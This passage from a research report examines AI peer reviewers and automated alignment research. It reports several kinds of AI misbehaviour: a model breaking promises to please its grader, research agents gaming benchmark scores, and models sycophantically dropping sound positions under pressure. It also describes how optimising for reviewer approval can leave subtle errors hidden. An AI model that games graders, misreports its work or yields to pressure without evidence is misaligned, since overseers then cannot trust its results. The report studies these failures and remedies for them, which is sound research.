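The Stanford tool also misses many errors that are visible on the page. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, it found 40.7% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers. Its 0.65-point rise is large for a tool that, in ResearchArena, scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. If the rise reflected quality, the revised papers would be far better than typical accepted papers, which is hard to believe of rejected papers after about nine hours of automated work each.

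*LLM-REVal* (2025) hints at how people judge such improvements. The researchers took 15 pairs of papers on the same topic, one by a person and one by a model, in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the model's paper. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the model's in 33.3%. In papers that a model had revised to answer criticism, 81 of the 174 issues that text edits could fix (47%) had improved, so the AI reviewers' higher scores were partly justified. Blind human comparisons of the original and final papers from *AppliedScientist* would show whether the same is true there.

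### Errors that survive because nobody sees them

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a more general argument about work that people or models optimise for approval. It focuses on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some AI companies hope that AI agents will do more and more of this research, and that it will show whether the next, more capable model is safe to release. The paper argues that relying on AI agents for this research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

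They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, and experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people reliably recognise a good result. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research has many of them. For example, researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it causes harm, so they test it in artificial settings and have to judge how far the results apply to real use.

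Revising for approval changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's draft contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and the agent fixes everything the reviewer catches. The draft now has half as many errors, but 45 of the remaining 50 are subtle errors, which the reviewer tends to miss. If the reviewer checks again and catches errors at the same rates, it will find about 9, down from 50 the first time. Complaints have fallen by 82% but errors by only 50%, even though the agent did nothing except fix what the reviewer caught.

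Human authors also fix what reviewers complain about and leave the rest. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect AI research to be worse. Agents may make strange mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also produce more work than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

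They also worry that errors in different studies may be linked. Suppose ten studies each support the safety of a new model and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about six in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, as are AI reviewers built on similar models.

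Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity undermined the idea. In alignment, the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous model, so the first assessment has to be right.

The argument is largely theoretical and provides no estimate of how many hidden errors to expect. But it is clearly stronger for an AI reviewer than for a human one, because an agent can put a draft through an AI reviewer hundreds of times. Training could make matters worse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. They tested a late version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.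 It broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials when they had led it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they had led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

### Tests fixed in advance

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer a partial answer to Bowkis and colleagues, arguing that automated research is much safer when its success is measured by tests chosen beforehand and doesn't depend on convincing a reader. Their agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

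For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score measures how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark, then takes the geometric mean. A method that closes the whole gap on one benchmark and none of it on another scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single test. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the system rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

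The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' own ranking beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. Selection can't explain this, because nobody had used the hidden benchmark to rank that method. The researchers later used the hidden scores to choose among leading methods for further tests, and checked the chosen ones with a separate audit that simulates difficult conversations. Most still beat the untreated model. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

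The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. This comparison is less convincing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, which favors lucky scores, and the researchers couldn't refine their ideas after seeing results.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure. Fixed tests therefore don't remove the pressure to game a score, but they make gaming easier to find and let researchers check a result on data that wasn't used to select it.

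This approach suits some research questions much better than others.

| Question | Can a test fixed in advance answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does this training method reduce a known failure on unseen questions? | Yes |
| Do the paper's numbers match what the code produces? | Yes |
| Is the idea new? | Partly, since a search can find earlier work but can't prove that none exists |
| Does the benchmark measure the behaviour that matters in real use? | No |
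| Do ten related studies together show that a model is safe? | No |
| Is the result important, and does the abstract describe it fairly? | No |

Chen and colleagues similarly caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet. Judgement still affects the results, because people chose the ten failures and the tests for them, and a language model grades the answers in some of the benchmarks.

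Most research papers raise some questions that a reviewer can test and others that require judgement. A reviewer can rerun a method on new data to settle whether it gained three points on a benchmark. Whether that gain justifies the first sentence of the abstract is a matter of judgement, and an author rewarded for a high score benefits most from working on that sentence.

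## What makes an AI reviewer harder to sway without good reason?

Authors can sway an AI reviewer through the paper itself and through their reply to its criticisms, and a remedy that works at one stage may not work at the other. Researchers have proposed remedies for both stages, but have tested several of them only on general questions, not on papers.

### Scoring each claim against its evidence

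The most direct remedy for overclaiming is to compare every claim with the paper's results before rating the paper. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for claims in the abstract and introduction. They started with 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, each of which had received the same overall score from all its human reviewers.

Eight language models judged whether each sentence of the abstract and introduction stated an original claim central to the paper. A majority vote produced 10,641 claims, about twelve per paper. The models then searched the rest of the paper for sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim. They returned sentence numbers instead of copying the sentences, which made it harder to invent a quotation.

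Finally, each model gave the claim an overstatement score between 0 (fully supported) and 1 (a major exaggeration), once from the paper alone and again with the paper and each of its human reviews. The average of these scores was the reference score for each claim in the test set. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to find the evidence and score the claims without the human reviews.

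In a demonstration, researchers reworded a claim from a real paper several times and kept the evidence the same. A version in which the authors "formally prove" an effect scored 0.85 for overclaiming, because the paper contained only experiments. A version that presented the effect as one of several, and as something the observations suggest, scored 0.1. Most of the AI reviewers in the wording experiments instead rated assertive versions higher than cautious ones. But a model that had only learned to distrust strong words would also rank the demonstration's versions correctly. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the same bold claim once with strong evidence and once with weak evidence.

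Two people with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims to check the automatic scores. Agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, considered 0.667 the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. James and colleagues compared the trained models only with the automatic scores. The best of these models, a small Qwen model that could see figures, correlated with those scores at 0.65 and was off by 0.15 on average.

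The human reviews raised the average score by only 0.03, but they raised most of the low scores and lowered most of the high ones. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. Regression to the mean would produce some of the same pattern if the models had scored the claims twice without seeing the reviews.

The method's larger gap is in the evidence step, which asks for passages that *support* a claim. A result that undercuts the claim can be left out before scoring starts, so an abstract that leads with the largest of four accurate estimates might well pass. The system also assumes that the reported results are true. James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a reason for closer human reading, not as grounds for rejection. They didn't test whether seeing these scores makes an AI reviewer's ratings steadier. The trained models are cheap to run, but they learned from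 machine-learning papers and may need adapting for other fields.

*ProReviewer* builds a similar check into the review itself. As it reads, the system marks every claim in a log as to be verified, supported, weak or invalid, and uses the log to decide what to read next. The software rejects any strength or weakness that doesn't cite a log entry. In a human audit, the cited entries supported 98.3% of the points in its reviews, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper. An author can at least see and dispute the entry behind a criticism. The system costs more to run than a reviewer that reads the paper once, and it still missed nearly three-quarters of the faults researchers had planted.

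### Judging a reply one concern at a time

Checking claims doesn't help if the reviewer later drops a sound criticism just because the authors object. If the reviewer reads the whole rebuttal and then gives one new score, a good answer to one point or a confident tone can raise its opinion of everything else. It can avoid this by judging the reply to each criticism separately.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Rebuttal Bench, a test of this skill. An AI agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built it from published reviews and replies, following detailed human instructions. Each of its ten tasks contains a reviewer's comments on one paper and the authors' reply. The tested model has to separate the comments into individual concerns and label each one.

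| Label | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Resolved | Supplies evidence that fully meets the request |
| Partially resolved | Supplies relevant evidence but leaves out a key part or substitutes something weaker |
| Not resolved | Ignores the point, declines it without good reason or leaves it for future work |
| Deflected | Sounds polite and fluent but offers no new evidence and no concrete change |

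The model must also quote the evidence, name its type (such as a new experiment, a new citation or argument alone) and explain what is still missing. In some tasks, the reviewer has already replied that the authors' response was satisfactory. The instructions tell the model not to treat this as proof, so it has to compare what the reviewer requested with what the authors supplied.

In one task, the reviewer of a study of the brain and movement in mice asked the authors to trace certain cells back from the spinal cord and record muscle activity in awake animals. The authors traced the connections in the other direction and admitted that they lacked the technical ability to make the recordings. The reviewer was satisfied, but the answer key marks the tracing as partially resolved and the recordings as not resolved.

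This rule stops a model from deferring to someone who may have been persuaded too easily, but it can also be too strict. Reviewers sometimes ask for more than a paper needs, and an expert may reasonably decide that a weaker experiment is enough. The labels record only whether the authors met a request, not whether the paper's conclusions now hold.

The table shows models' scores out of 100 on the final version and on an easier version, which the agent built from only a one-sentence human brief.

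| Model | One-sentence brief | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

These scores reflect more than the share of concerns a model judged correctly. In the mouse task, correct labels earn only 2 of the 8.5 marks, and the rest go to things like accurate quotation and naming the type of evidence. Each model attempted each task only once.

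The AI agent also wrote the answer key, and a wrong key would lower scores just as a hard question would. Of the versions that passed automatic quality checks, Li and colleagues kept the one on which Muse Spark scored lowest, which probably makes that model look worse than it is. They didn't use Claude Opus 5's or Nemotron's scores to choose the version, so those scores are fairer. Even so, Opus 5 lost a third of the marks on a task that involved only judging rebuttals.

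*RebuttalAgent* (2026) treats a reviewer's satisfaction in nearly the opposite way. It trains a model to score authors' replies, using data that count a real reply as high quality if the reviewer then raised the paper's score, although the team also graded these replies by hand. If reviewers sometimes give way to confidence, as the AI reviewers tested by Wang and colleagues did, the model could learn to reward confidence. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, proposes better criteria, including whether the reply covers every concern, rests on evidence and makes promises that the authors then keep.

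### Three replies and a written rule

Suppose an AI reviewer gives a paper on machine translation a 4 on ICLR's 2026 scale, one step below the acceptance line. It makes three criticisms and notes that only one, a missing control, keeps the rating below 6. Before seeing any reply, it writes down what would settle each criticism, so that the authors can't persuade it to accept less afterwards. The authors then send a new experiment, a reworded claim and a promise.

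| Criticism | What would settle it | What the authors send | Label | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain may come from extra training data | A run with the same data but without the new method | That run, which shows that most of the gain comes from the method | Resolved | 4 becomes 6 |
| The abstract claims success in all languages, but the paper tests two | More languages or a narrower claim | An abstract that names the two languages | Resolved | None |
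| All the tests use small models | Results from a large model | A promise of future work | Not resolved | None |

The control experiment justifies the higher rating because it answers the criticism that had held the rating down. If the gain had disappeared, the authors would still have met the request, but the rating should have fallen. The record therefore has to include what the new evidence showed as well as a label.

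The reworded abstract removes an overclaim without adding any results. If the reviewer had taken a point off for the overclaim, it could now restore that point. It should not raise the score further, because authors who exaggerate and then correct themselves shouldn't score higher than authors who described the same results accurately from the start. If the original contribution score relied on the claim about all languages, that score should fall.

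A promise to run the large-model test shouldn't change the verdict, however sincere it is, because Chen and Gurevych found that authors don't keep all their commitments. A conference that cares about the test can make it a condition of acceptance and check the final version for it.

The written rule could allow a rating to change only if the record lists new data, a new argument or a correction, and to rise by no more than the criticism originally lowered it. Under this rule, a reply that merely insisted the control was unnecessary would count as deflected and leave the rating at 4. The limit would need an exception for a reviewer that had misunderstood the whole paper, since one correction could then remove several criticisms.

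The rule could still fail if the reviewer decides on a score first and then fills in the record to match. In Preiss and Yang's experiment, the tone of a review tended to follow the score. It would be safer to have a second model fill in the labels without seeing the score.

### Instructions, fresh judges and access to code

Telling a reviewer to be stricter takes almost no effort, but in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* it lowered the ratings without consistently making the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

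Instructions not to give way have done little better. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. The share of right answers it abandoned when challenged fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 13.4% to 14.2%, but neither change was measurable. The model could reply in only a few sentences, which may have been too little space to follow the instruction. Shapira and colleagues found that warning models about users' opinions made them follow users less often. But the models also followed trustworthy sources less often, even though the instructions mentioned only users. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87) across four commercial models.

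Asking a model to make a specific check seems to work better than telling it to be strict. The models that Yun and colleagues tested overrated treatments much less when they first had to decide whether the abstract contained spin. A review prompt could similarly require an AI reviewer to name the result that supports each main claim before scoring the paper.

Another option is to give the criticism and the reply to a separate judge that didn't write the review and isn't in conversation with the author. In Kim and Khashabi's quiz experiment, models that saw both answers side by side were less willing to switch, whether the new answer was right or wrong, so a separate judge would probably yield less to good replies as well as empty ones. The judge also needs to read the paper, which adds only one more reading, because otherwise the longer argument could win whether or not it is true.

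*DIAGPaper* (2026) uses several models to address the opposite problem, wrong criticisms. A simulated author challenges each criticism. The exchange ends when the author produces evidence from the paper that the reviewer can't counter, or when both agree that the criticism is partly valid. It also stops after three rounds if the scores for validity and evidence are still low. This could correct misreadings, but a simulated author that has only the paper can't supply a missing experiment. It also takes many more steps. A review with 27 weaknesses, the median for the later of the two Claude Opus models that Guo checked, would need up to 81 exchanges at three rounds per criticism.

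None of the remedies so far checks whether the reported results are real. A reviewer can detect an invented control experiment only with access to the code and logs, which helped the model in Luo and colleagues' test. This access may matter most during a rebuttal, when authors run new experiments in a few days and report them in a paragraph. But authors have to prepare the files, some data are confidential, and the reviewer has to read what it receives, which two of the three agents in ResearchArena seem to have done only superficially.

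### Training a model to hold its ground

Developers can also train a model not to give way, but this can make it less able to accept corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested this on four small open models, measuring separately how often a model gives way to bare insistence and how often it accepts evidence.

The researchers trained each model to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as changes in percentage points. A good result is a fall in the columns for giving way and a rise in the columns for accepting evidence.

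| Type of question | Trained to resist: gives way | Trained to resist: accepts evidence | Trained on both: gives way | Trained on both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it more resistant on all four types of question, but much worse at using evidence on two of them. The decline was largest in checking claims, the task most like reviewing a paper. Training it on both resisting pressure and using evidence reversed most of the decline, though the model then gave way more often on mathematics. Even with joint training, the two skills failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question type. Qwen3-8B, which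 had rarely given way before, did so more often on all four types after training to resist.

All four models also corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented the evidence as a personal claim rather than a reference note. The difference was 7 to 15 points. An AI reviewer with the same tendency would undervalue good evidence because it came from the author, and training it to resist pressure could make this worse.

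Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to avoid the trade-off between resisting pressure and responding to evidence by rewarding each separately. They wrote two opposing pieces of evidence for each question and had a user insist on one answer, sometimes claiming authority. They scored resistance to pressure by comparing the model's answer with the one it gave to the same evidence without pressure. A model that ignored the evidence would lose points, because its answer was supposed to change with the evidence.

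All five trained models became steadier under pressure and more responsive to evidence. However, the researchers used the same kind of automatic text comparison to reward the models and to measure the results, so the models may partly have learned to score well on that comparison. In a more convincing outside test, users hinted at a wrong answer in ways the training had not covered, and the models' tendency to follow the hint fell by up to 17 points.

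Measures of success can miss harm caused by training. In one test in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), training cut a model's sycophancy score from 23% to 4%. The study also reports that models kept their positions longer in extended arguments, but only one part of that benchmark penalises a model for always giving the same answer, as the study acknowledges.

These three studies used general questions, so their results may not carry over to research papers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) is closer to peer review. It trained one model to write reviews and another to write rebuttals, and people preferred their output to that of GPT-5 and Gemini. The study suggests that researchers could next train the two against each other. If the rebuttal model were rewarded for raising scores, it could learn to persuade without evidence, as authors can. The reviewer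 would then need a penalty for rejecting good rebuttals as well as for accepting empty ones, or it could avoid penalties by rejecting them all.

### Why every remedy needs testing on valid rebuttals

Counting a reviewer's total mistakes doesn't solve this problem, because most of its criticisms are probably right. Suppose 90 of a reviewer's 100 criticisms are valid and 10 are false, and the authors answer the valid ones with denials without evidence and the false ones with proof.

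| Invented reviewer | Valid criticisms it drops | False criticisms it keeps | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed | 18 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 19 |
| After training to resist | 6 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| Never gives way | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10 |

The total number of mistakes falls at each step, so the reviewer seems to improve. But when an author proves that a criticism is false, the easily swayed reviewer withdraws it 90% of the time, the trained reviewer 40% of the time, and the reviewer that never gives way 0% of the time. Studies of any remedy therefore have to report the two kinds of mistake separately.

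Researchers can test whether an AI reviewer withdraws criticism only when a rebuttal is valid by using papers whose contents they control. They could take a paper with a control experiment in its appendix and make a copy without that experiment. Both versions would get the same criticism, that the control is missing, and the same confident author reply, that it is in the appendix. The reply would be true for the original and false for the copy, so a good reviewer would withdraw the criticism only for the original. Any difference between the reviewer's responses, averaged over enough papers and repeated runs, must come from checking the appendix, because the criticism and reply are identical.
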